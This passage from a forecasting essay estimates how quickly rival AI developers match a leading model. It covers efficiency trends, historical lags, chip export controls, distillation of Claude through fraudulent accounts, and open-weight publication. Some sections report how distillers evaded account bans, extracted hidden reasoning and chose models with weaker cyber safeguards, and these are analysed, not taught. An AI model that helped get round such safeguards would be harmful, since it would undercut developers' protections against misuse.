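Epoch AI's newsletter estimates tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, while the MIRI author's overall guess is twentyfold, with an interval of 2 to 200. For rivals that don't use the leader's outputs, threefold to tenfold a year seems reasonable. At those rates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would need between one and two years to build the capability.

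The MIRI author also made a testable forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025, after training that used about 3.8 × 10^24 calculations. He predicted that within a year some model would score 65 with a twentieth of that training compute. One of his critics predicted about a thirteenth, so their forecasts were closer than their argument suggested. But Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index, and neither forecast specified a version of the index, so current scores can't be used to check either one.

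### How long earlier leads lasted

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, published a replica of the same size, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in rented computing. They were able to do this within six months and without a laboratory because OpenAI had published the method and the computing was cheap. OpenAI released its own full version in November.

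GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was harder to match. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, reports that DeepMind, Google's sister company, had a better model, Gopher, in December 2020 but published nothing about it until December 2021. GPT-3's lead had lasted seven months, but for another year outsiders would have thought it was intact. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself was Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022.

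Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million, and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B. The cost of equal performance had thus fallen sevenfold in two years, or about 2.7-fold a year. Newer chips may explain most of that, since Nvidia's A100 could be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI had used. Meta followed GPT-3's recipe closely, although DeepMind had by then found a better balance between model size and training data. Cottier calculates that using this balance would have cut the cost another threefold, raising the annual fall to about 4.6-fold, in line with the slower rates in the table above.

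GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted over 30 models at that scale, from several developers. This count leaves out some models that matched GPT-4's capability with less computing. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was trained with well under half of 10^25 calculations, yet it scored 65.9 on the same version of the index on which GPT-4 scored 21.5. Someone who waits for rivals to match the leader's computing will therefore usually notice too late that those rivals have matched its capability.

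Costs fell just as quickly. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model than the original GPT-4, cost $5.6 million in chip rental. GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million. If the figures are comparable, the cost fell about 18-fold in 21 months, or about fivefold a year. They may not be, because DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier experiments and staff, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the $100 million covers.

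In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model that November and released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview.

| Leader's model | Follower | Time | Follower's stated or estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen's copy | 6 months | About $50,000 |
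| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7 months, unpublished | Not estimated here |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B (Meta) | 23 months | $1.7 million |
| o1 preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | $294,000, on top of DeepSeek-V3 |

From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the nearest rival's lag hardly changed, but the number of possible rivals shrank. Two graduates could copy GPT-2, whereas Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3, only machine-learning companies with more than $10 million, sometimes with academic or state partners, developed publicly known models like it. Forecasts about the second holder of a capability should therefore use a different value of F from forecasts about the tenth.

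DeepSeek-R1 also shows a limit of the formula. DeepSeek already had a strong base model, and turning it into a reasoning model cost only $294,000 more. Money was no barrier, so F was effectively 1 and t was zero. DeepSeek spent the four months working out the method and applying it. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 improved at hacking in the same way. When a leader's new skill comes from post-training, any rival with a comparable base model can follow as soon as it knows how, and an estimate based on the cost of the leader's whole model will give a date that is much too late.

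### What followers learn from the leader

Cottier thinks the most valuable thing DeepMind and Google learned from GPT-3 was that such a model was worth building. They already had the engineers, data and computing power, but hadn't realised how useful a larger language model would be, or how predictably the benefits grew with size. He estimates that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling research behind it, another developer would have taken about six months to discover one or the other, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Keeping the model's existence secret might therefore have delayed rivals by a few months.

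Published training details saved followers less. Rethink Priorities estimates that knowing all of GPT-3's training settings would cut the computing cost of replicating it by 8%. The volunteer group EleutherAI saved about a month by reusing OpenAI's settings, but lost about two months because nobody had released suitable training software. Meta, with more engineers, lost only two weeks to the same problem. Published settings and software matter most to the weakest followers, who are rarely the first to match a leader.

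Skilled staff can also make up for a lack of money. Cottier estimates that a developer with about $2 million for computing in 2022 could have replicated GPT-3 only with the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories. With $10 million, which leaves room for failed runs, it would have needed about four people with two years' combined experience training models with at least a billion parameters.

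Staff who change employers also take methods with them. Anthropic is the clearest early case. People who had worked on GPT-3 founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, and they could build a similar model without any document from their old employer. Cottier could not count these moves, and a forecaster who watches only publications will miss them. A senior researcher's departure for a well-funded rival is a reason to shorten the estimate for that rival, but little reason to change the estimates for other developers.

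In 1964 the US government's weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began the *Nth Country Experiment* to test how far public knowledge alone would go. It hired physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew nothing secret about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design a bomb from published sources. Three people took part, spending about three person-years on the work over two and a half years. They could describe a test in writing, and experts at the laboratory would tell them the likely result. The laboratory's weapons experts judged the final design credible.

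So by the mid-1960s secrecy about the design was a weak barrier that would not have held back Sweden or Canada. But the physicists never had to obtain plutonium or build anything, and the laboratory gave them test results that a country would have had to pay for. In AI the equivalent expense is the training run. Cottier likewise found that access to computing power had held followers back most, followed by expertise, with ideas and data far behind. The comparison with the experiment is weaker for models since GPT-4, because developers now publish much less than physicists had about fission by 1964. Even so, the o1 case suggests that a good team can work out an unpublished method in months.

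### Export controls on chips

If computing is the main obstacle, a government can slow its rivals by limiting their supply of chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls raise F in the formula because they leave a Chinese developer with less computing than its money would otherwise buy. They don't affect g much, since algorithms spread across borders through papers and through people who know them.

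Chinese developers have found several ways around US export controls on AI chips. Nvidia designed the H800 with slower links between chips to comply with the 2022 rules, and sold it legally until the government tightened them in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s. Others buy smuggled chips. A US indictment described in dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* alleges that smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies, so inspectors would not notice that the real ones had gone to China. Companies can also rent computing in data centres abroad and train on chips that never enter China.

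On 16 November 2026, the US government moved to restrict China's rental of American AI chips, with rules that took effect three days later. According to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), the aim is to limit China's ability to train its best models on American chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* explains that companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need American licences for advanced chips, because officials think buyers there are especially likely to divert them. The rules also cover overseas data centres that provide companies in restricted countries with large amounts of remote computing, and operators must check their customers more strictly.

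How much this could delay Chinese developers depends on how much computing they rent. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If the rules removed all of that quarter, Chinese developers would have 75% of the computing they would otherwise have, so F would be 1/0.75, or 1.33. The delay would be about three months if algorithms improve threefold a year, two months at sixfold and just over one month at 16-fold. It would be longer if developers rent mainly the best chips and use them for training, and shorter if the government grants many licences or smuggling increases.

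It is harder to tell whether the controls have lengthened the lag so far. The best argument that they have not is that the leading Chinese models are only months behind, and DeepSeek matched o1 two years after the controls began. Some critics add that the shortage of chips led Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. That may be true, but DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with more chips could use them too.

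None of this shows what the lag would have been without controls. DeepSeek bought its H800s legally, so R1 is weak evidence about the effect of the stricter rules that followed. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of an American policy. Smuggling chips and renting computing abroad are costly and risky, and companies would have little reason to do either if they could get all the computing they needed at home.

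Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to export to China. This is one person's research, posted on social media. If he is right, the export controls have leaked badly, and the short lag is not evidence that Chinese developers can keep up without the best chips. Stricter enforcement could then lengthen a lag that earlier controls barely changed.

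The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers, but nobody has measured by how much. A delay of one to three months would be hard to detect, because published estimates of the lag differ by more than that. For a forecast about 2027, the new rules justify adding a month or two, but not years, to the expected lag of Chinese developers. The rules have no direct effect on American or European rivals.

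### Could the gap widen?

Leaders spend more on each generation of models. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the largest investors double their spending on training about every two years. Whenever the leader's budget doubles relative to a follower's, the follower's wait grows by ln 2 / ln g years, where g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. That is 7.6 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, 4.6 months at sixfold and three months at 16-fold. Spending rose much faster between GPT-3 and GPT-4, from about $4.6 million to as much as $100 million in three years, by the figures that Pilz and colleagues use. A developer whose budget had stayed at $4.6 million would have had to wait 2.8 years after GPT-4 to match it at the threefold rate.

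The closest rivals didn't keep their budgets fixed, which is why the lag behind the leader has stayed at months. If both budgets grow s-fold a year and the leader spends R times as much as the follower, the lag is

lag = ln R / (ln g + ln s)

With R at 10, g at 3 and budgets that double every year, the lag is 1.3 years, compared with 2.1 for a follower whose budget never grows. Rising costs therefore delay the tenth holder much more than the second, which may not be delayed at all if it can raise as much money as the leader. Pilz and colleagues also expect exponential growth in spending to last only for a limited time. Once it slows, poorer developers will start to catch up with the leaders again.

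AI systems that do research could also widen the gap between developers. A leader could use its best model to improve its algorithms, then use those algorithms to build a better model, and repeat the process. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research, r, defined so that doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress keeps accelerating when r is above 1. Published estimates of r fall both above and below 1.

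Epoch AI's newsletter tentatively argues against a sharp acceleration, on the grounds that many past gains came from applying a few inventions with ever more computing power, which automated researchers would still need. It nevertheless gives about a 15% chance that algorithms would improve 100,000-fold in a year if AI took over AI research. If the leader alone had such a system and kept the results secret, rivals improving tenfold a year would need five years to make the same progress. They would be four years behind at the end of the leader's year, a much longer lag than any in the record of language models.

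A smaller speedup in research may not widen the gap, because rivals a few months behind will soon have research systems nearly as good and can often rent the leader's in the meantime. The outcome depends partly on whether the leader sells access to its best research model. Selling access speeds up competitors along with the leader, while keeping the model for its own staff gives the leader an advantage that rivals cannot buy and that outsiders will not see by measuring released models.

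## Estimating how much rivals gain by training on a leader's outputs

When a company sells access to its best model, rivals can train on the model's answers. To distil a model, a developer writes a large set of questions, sends them to the stronger model (the *teacher*) and stores the answers. The developer then trains its own model (the *student*) to predict each answer from the question. After enough examples, the student answers new questions much as the teacher would.

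Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes two forms of distillation. A developer that has the teacher model's weights can train the student model to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word. These probabilities carry more information than the text alone. Customers of a closed model usually see only text, so a rival has to train on that. DeepSeek turned small Qwen and Llama models into reasoning models by training them on text from its own R1.

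### What a student can and cannot learn

Developers teach models to reason largely by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that generating those attempts takes most of the computing. Distillation is cheap because the distiller pays only for finished answers. Lambert adds that for a company with more money than chips, buying answers is one of the few ways to get more computing power.

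A student model can't complete its training on a teacher's outputs alone, because in reinforcement learning it has to learn from its own attempts. The teacher's outputs also contain only a small part of what it learned in its main training run, so the student still needs a strong base model. The teacher's safeguards don't carry over either, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

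Gudibande and colleagues warned in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that student models copied a teacher model's style without its ability. On tasks unlike the training examples, the gap between student and teacher barely closed, according to notes by the blogger ziyunli. Later experiments show larger gains when the student trains on the teacher's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports tests on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview as teachers.

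| What the student trained on | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers, no reasoning | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| A teacher's written reasoning | 52–55% | 12–16% |

A gain of about 50 points on school maths is far more than a change in style, though part of it may be trivial, since a model that starts near zero may not know what form of answer the test expects. On the harder problems, the teacher's reasoning added only one to five points over training on plain questions and answers, which is closer to what we would expect from the 2023 warning. The student model was also tiny, so these results are weak evidence of how much a frontier-sized model would gain.

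### The evidence that rivals do it at scale

OpenAI told a US House committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In June, it accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of another 28.8 million exchanges in a letter to senators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Anthropic's September report raised most of these counts.

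| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None given | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu AI | None given | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
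| Xiaomi | None given | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | None given | | |

The periods differ in length, so the daily averages are a better comparison than the totals. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate is more than three times as high. Alibaba's June and September counts overlap, so adding them would double-count some of the activity.

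The exchange counts also overstate the number of new training examples. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its replies. However, the counts leave out anything Anthropic failed to detect and anything taken from other companies.

These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* notes that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's earlier counts, and SCSP is an American policy group that favours stronger protection. Anthropic also has a policy interest. It supports chip controls, and in February it argued that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models and so does not show that the controls have failed. OpenAI competes with the company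 it accused. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both face complaints about training on other people's work without permission.

The White House took up the charge in April, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. The strongest government version is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory in which the agencies call distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But forecasters need to know how much a company gained, and scale only measures how hard it tried.

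The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, even though OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but we can't use the list as written to explain how the original R1 caught up with o1.

On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations against the companies as lacking evidence and cited the short interval between American and Chinese releases as a sign of Chinese ability (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Successful distillation would also produce a short interval, so the interval favours neither side. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Beijing rejected the agencies' advisory the day after it appeared.

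The ministry added that American companies distil Chinese models too. This has some support. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a claim by the South China Morning Post that Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, was trained early on with data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other models. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so generating training data with it doesn't require false accounts.

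The combined evidence makes it very likely that several Chinese developers trained on Claude's answers in 2026, but it is much weaker on what they gained from it.

### How much of a follower's progress it explains

Lambert tried to estimate from the February counts how much training data the exchanges provided. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. If each Moonshot and MiniMax exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the two developers together would have had 150 to 400 billion tokens. That would be enough to improve a model noticeably, since Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens at the equivalent stage of training. He still doubted that distillation was crucial, or that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag.

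Lambert's conclusion about DeepSeek needs revising, because Anthropic counted more exchanges by the company every day in July than in the whole earlier campaign. His method would put Alibaba's 151 million exchanges at 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But the US agencies report only "billions of tokens" for six companies together, so even the order of magnitude is uncertain.

More data doesn't bring a proportional gain, either. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains that teachers' answers help mainly at the start of post-training, by giving a model its first examples of a new behaviour. They help most when a developer enters a field in which it has little experience. The long process of filtering and reinforcement learning that follows accounts for a growing share of the final performance. The strongest model isn't always the best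 teacher, and sometimes a teacher's answers make the student worse. Lambert concludes that distillation matters less than it used to.

Anthropic disagrees. In its experiments, it found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also found that a student model trained on general reasoning can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges barely cover those subjects. If that is right, counting questions about hacking will miss most of the transfer. Anthropic is well placed to run such experiments, but "significant uplift" can't be converted into an estimate in months.

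The history of the gap partly supports Lambert. On the ECI, by SCSP's approximate reading, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and only three points behind in January 2025. By November 2025 the gap had grown to nine. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so Chinese developers had probably closed much of the gap before the known campaigns began, and the gap widened during the campaigns' first year. However, earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and R1 is one of the disputed models. SCSP also warns that benchmark scores cannot show how much of a developer's progress came from distillation.

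The difference between the sixfold and 16-fold estimates of yearly algorithmic progress doesn't measure distillation either, because the two studies used different indices and methods.

The most direct way to measure the gain would be to train the same base model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without. At the frontier this is expensive, and a developer accused of training on a rival's outputs has little reason to publish the result. Outsiders can at least check whether a model had a particular teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined two models trained on R1's outputs and twelve that other developers had built from those two by further training. On both sets of test questions, all 14 still responded detectably more like R1 than their original base models did. The resemblance did not consistently grow or fade with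 further training. Such a test could help identify a model's teacher, but a model can resemble its teacher closely and have gained little from it.

### Kimi K3's debt to Claude

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that distillation from Claude had clearly contributed to the model's capabilities but was "nothing close to the whole story". He estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six. He attributed much of its improvement to size. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model so far. A preliminary ECI score placed it exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models.

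The trend is good evidence that K3 got no exceptional boost. It doesn't rule out some help from distillation, because the earlier models on the trend line may have benefited from it too.

Observers disagree about which Claude model was the teacher. Mowshowitz suspected mainly Fable 5, and the US agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came too late to matter. Anthropic released it on 9 June, and a US export order took it offline from 12 June to 1 July, so the public could use it for only about 18 days before K3 appeared. At its average rate of 250,000 exchanges a day, Moonshot would have needed four days to collect a million answers, which Lambert gives as the usual size of such a dataset. The later stages of training would have had to fit into the time left before K3 appeared.

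Anthropic's report also fits poorly with the agencies' claim. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and the attempt on Fable it describes was Zhipu's. Its account of Moonshot mostly concerns the older Opus models. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic didn't publish, but judging by what is public, K3 probably gained more from Opus than from Fable.

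### Limits on access

A developer can slow distillation by controlling who uses its model. Anthropic bans accounts that it links to distillation and can ask users it suspects to prove their identity. This raises a rival's costs, but Lambert considers it almost impossible to stop distillation entirely while a company sells API access to its best models. The company can't control where a model's outputs go once customers have them.

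A leading developer can also hide its model's reasoning. Anthropic now shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and Google made a similar change to Gemini, probably for the same reason. *The Distillation Game* found that the student model learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but still learned something. Anthropic reports that most of one company's attempts to obtain the hidden reasoning failed, but some succeeded. The US agencies recommend also subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. That would make the data less useful, but honest customers who look suspicious could get worse answers.

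Safeguards against misuse can have the same effect. According to Anthropic, Zhipu wanted to learn hacking skills from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, but Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the results until Zhipu gave up. It switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker.

Trusted-user programmes, such as Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, are stricter. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. It could have missed some, but a small group of known customers is much easier to watch than millions of strangers.

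The US government imposed the bluntest limit on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users and said that the government had not explained its security concern in detail.

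The department first allowed release to particular trusted partners, then withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who cited an evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. SC Media reports that the government acted after additional safeguards were in place. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI had also been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

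The order did little to slow distillation. It made Fable 5 unavailable as a teacher model for less than three weeks and did not cover the Opus models, the source of most reported distillation. But it showed that a government can close this route overnight if it accepts the disruption to ordinary customers.

### Adjusting the lag for models the public cannot use

Followers start collecting answers almost as soon as a model goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower that relies on distillation therefore can't start catching up until the public release, whereas one working independently can start as soon as it knows the capability exists.

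Suppose a follower needs eight months to match a model by its own work, or five months from the day it can train on the model's outputs. If the leader sells the model as soon as it announces it, the follower catches up in five months. If the leader waits two months after the announcement to sell it, the follower takes seven. If the leader never sells it, the follower takes eight. Nearly all published lags come from the first situation. Applying that five-month lag to a model that is never sold would put the forecast of its spread three months too early.

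The three months in the example are invented, and a forecaster has to use judgment to choose the real figure. Lambert's view implies that the effect is too small to see in the lag, while the agencies' view implies that Chinese developers would be far behind without American models' outputs. The history of the gap and K3's position on the trend line fit Lambert's view better, although the campaigns have grown since he first wrote. Adding one to three months to the lag seems defensible for a model that only a vetted group can use. The adjustment should be close to zero for a rival such as OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 made its own large gain in hacking skill in the same month as Mythos Preview.

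The adjustment also shrinks when another company sells a comparable model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The US agencies say Z.ai had taken billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Nobody has shown that the GPT-5.5 data caused that result. Still, a follower can learn a skill from any model that has it, so a forecast should count the period without a public teacher model from the first announcement until any company sells a comparable model.

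Followers may also need closed models less as open ones improve. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil from, because developers can modify and experiment with them. A developer that wants to distil GLM-5.3 can download it and generate as many answers as its own chips allow, without needing an account that could be banned.

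## Estimating whether someone will publish the weights

In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made much the same leap in hacking skill as Mythos Preview, yet the public gained nothing to download, because both companies kept their weights. A rival's success and a public download are separate events, and someone has to decide to publish before the first leads to the second. For a single follower,

P(download by date T) = P(it has the capability by T − d) × P(it publishes, given that it has the capability)

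where d is the time it takes to publish a finished model.

Both events happened that autumn. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* includes a results table that gives the model 74.7% on ExploitBench, where CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57.2%. By that measure, 211 days after Anthropic announced the skill it was holding back, the public could download a model that had it. The scores appear to be Moonshot's own, and a forecast that names CAISI as judge would still have to wait for CAISI's result. But the table gives GLM-5.3 the same 54.4% that Z.ai reported, which suggests that the scoring is comparable, and Kimi's margin over Mythos Preview is wide.

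### Why developers publish, and why they stop

The company with the best model can charge for it, but the company in fifth place needs another way to win users. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that by publishing weights, Chinese developers traded revenue for trust, worldwide adoption and name recognition. American usage supports the claim about adoption. Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) summarises a US congressional report on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Publishing may also help a company recruit, since engineers like to work on models that other people use, but this is hard to measure.

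Free weights also put pressure on rivals to lower their prices. The congressional report found that American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, but that is the extreme case. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median leading open model was about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% cheaper. Low model prices suit companies that earn their money elsewhere. Nvidia sells chips, and open models give it customers beyond a handful of large laboratories. Amazon rents out computing power and charges for running its open model Ergo on its own processors.

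Governments also encourage publication, within limits. In July 2026, Chinese leader Xi Jinping called on the world to "encourage open source and openness". Webster points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the same speech also called for security and control, so it doesn't commit Beijing to unlimited release.

The most common reason to stop publishing weights is money. Closed providers took 96% of what OpenRouter's users spent on models between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Open models have gained many users since then, but popularity alone doesn't pay for training runs. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3-fold to 4.6-fold, which Mozilla calls the first list-price increase for an open model. As a compromise, Moonshot lets anyone download K3.1 Pro but requires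 any company that sells it as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign an agreement.

Safety is the other reason. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training. On Moonshot's internal test, the published model solved 81% of the problems, and a version without the restriction solved 90.5%. The published model still beat Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench, so a developer's promise to limit a capability is weak evidence that the published model will lack it.

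### Who publishes near the frontier

| Developer | Leading model | Weights public? | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Yes | Own licence, with conditions for large businesses |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Yes | MIT licence for the earlier GLM-5.2, with almost no conditions |
| DeepSeek | V4 series, 2026 | Yes | Registered with Beijing for open release |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September 2026 | Yes | Free download |
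| Amazon | Ergo, December 2026 | Yes | Own licence, commercial use allowed under a list of banned uses |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling, July 2026 | Yes | Apache 2.0 licence, with few conditions |
| Alibaba | Newest flagship Qwen, late 2026 | No | Many earlier Qwen models are downloadable |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | No | Published its earlier Llama models |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No | Published two smaller models in August 2025 |

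France's Mistral also champions open models. It isn't in the table because none of its models has been the leading open model in the measurements of the lag.

Alibaba and Meta both became known for publishing their models' weights. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports more than a billion downloads of Qwen models, so Alibaba's decision to keep its newest flagship closed cuts off one of the largest sources of open weights. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reported that Meta had stepped back from open release, but in August Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. A forecaster can still expect open models from Meta, but can't assume that its best one will be among them. OpenAI has kept its flagship closed while releasing other models openly since 2025, when it published the weights of the two described in Amazon's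 *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS*.

### How often a capable follower publishes, and how soon

If we leave out OpenAI as a leader, six of the eight followers in the table (75%) published their leading model. With so few cases, it is prudent to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 7/10, or 70%.

That figure is probably too high, because a list that starts from well-known publishers misses companies that never publish. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and xAI also train large models, and if all four kept their best ones closed, adding them would lower the share to six in 12. A reasonable range for a follower chosen without regard to its record is therefore 50% to 70%. For a named company, the record is a better guide. Moonshot has published each of its recent flagships, so 90% would be reasonable for the next one if the law stays as it is. Anthropic has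 never published any weights, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), so its figure should be close to zero.

The delay is short.

| Model | Announced or on sale | Weights public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Later in August | At most 17 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November | 12 days |
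| Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 1 December | None |

Outsiders can't see how long a finished model sat inside the company before the announcement, so the true d is longer, perhaps by weeks of testing. Forecasters who estimate the first half of the formula from the lags Raschka calculates should not add d again, because those lags run to the day the weights came out and already include the wait.

Usually several followers are close to a capability, and only one of them has to publish. If each of three publishes with probability p, independently, the chance that at least one does is

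1 − (1 − p)³

or 88% when p is 50% and 97% when p is 70%. But their decisions are not independent. Four of the six publishers in the table are Chinese, and one order from Beijing could stop them all. Suppose the three followers are Chinese, and there is a 20% chance of such an order before the deadline. Then even the higher figure falls from 97% to 78%. More Chinese candidates would barely raise it, whereas one American publisher would help a good deal.

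### What governments have decided

The White House considered curbs on Chinese open models after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and for a few weeks US restrictions looked possible. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that officials preferred banning particular models to banning all of them. Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions, whose signatories included Microsoft and Palantir. OpenAI and Google signed some days later. Anthropic did not sign, although SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) places it among the opponents of a general ban. The New York Times also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, which compete with theirs on price.

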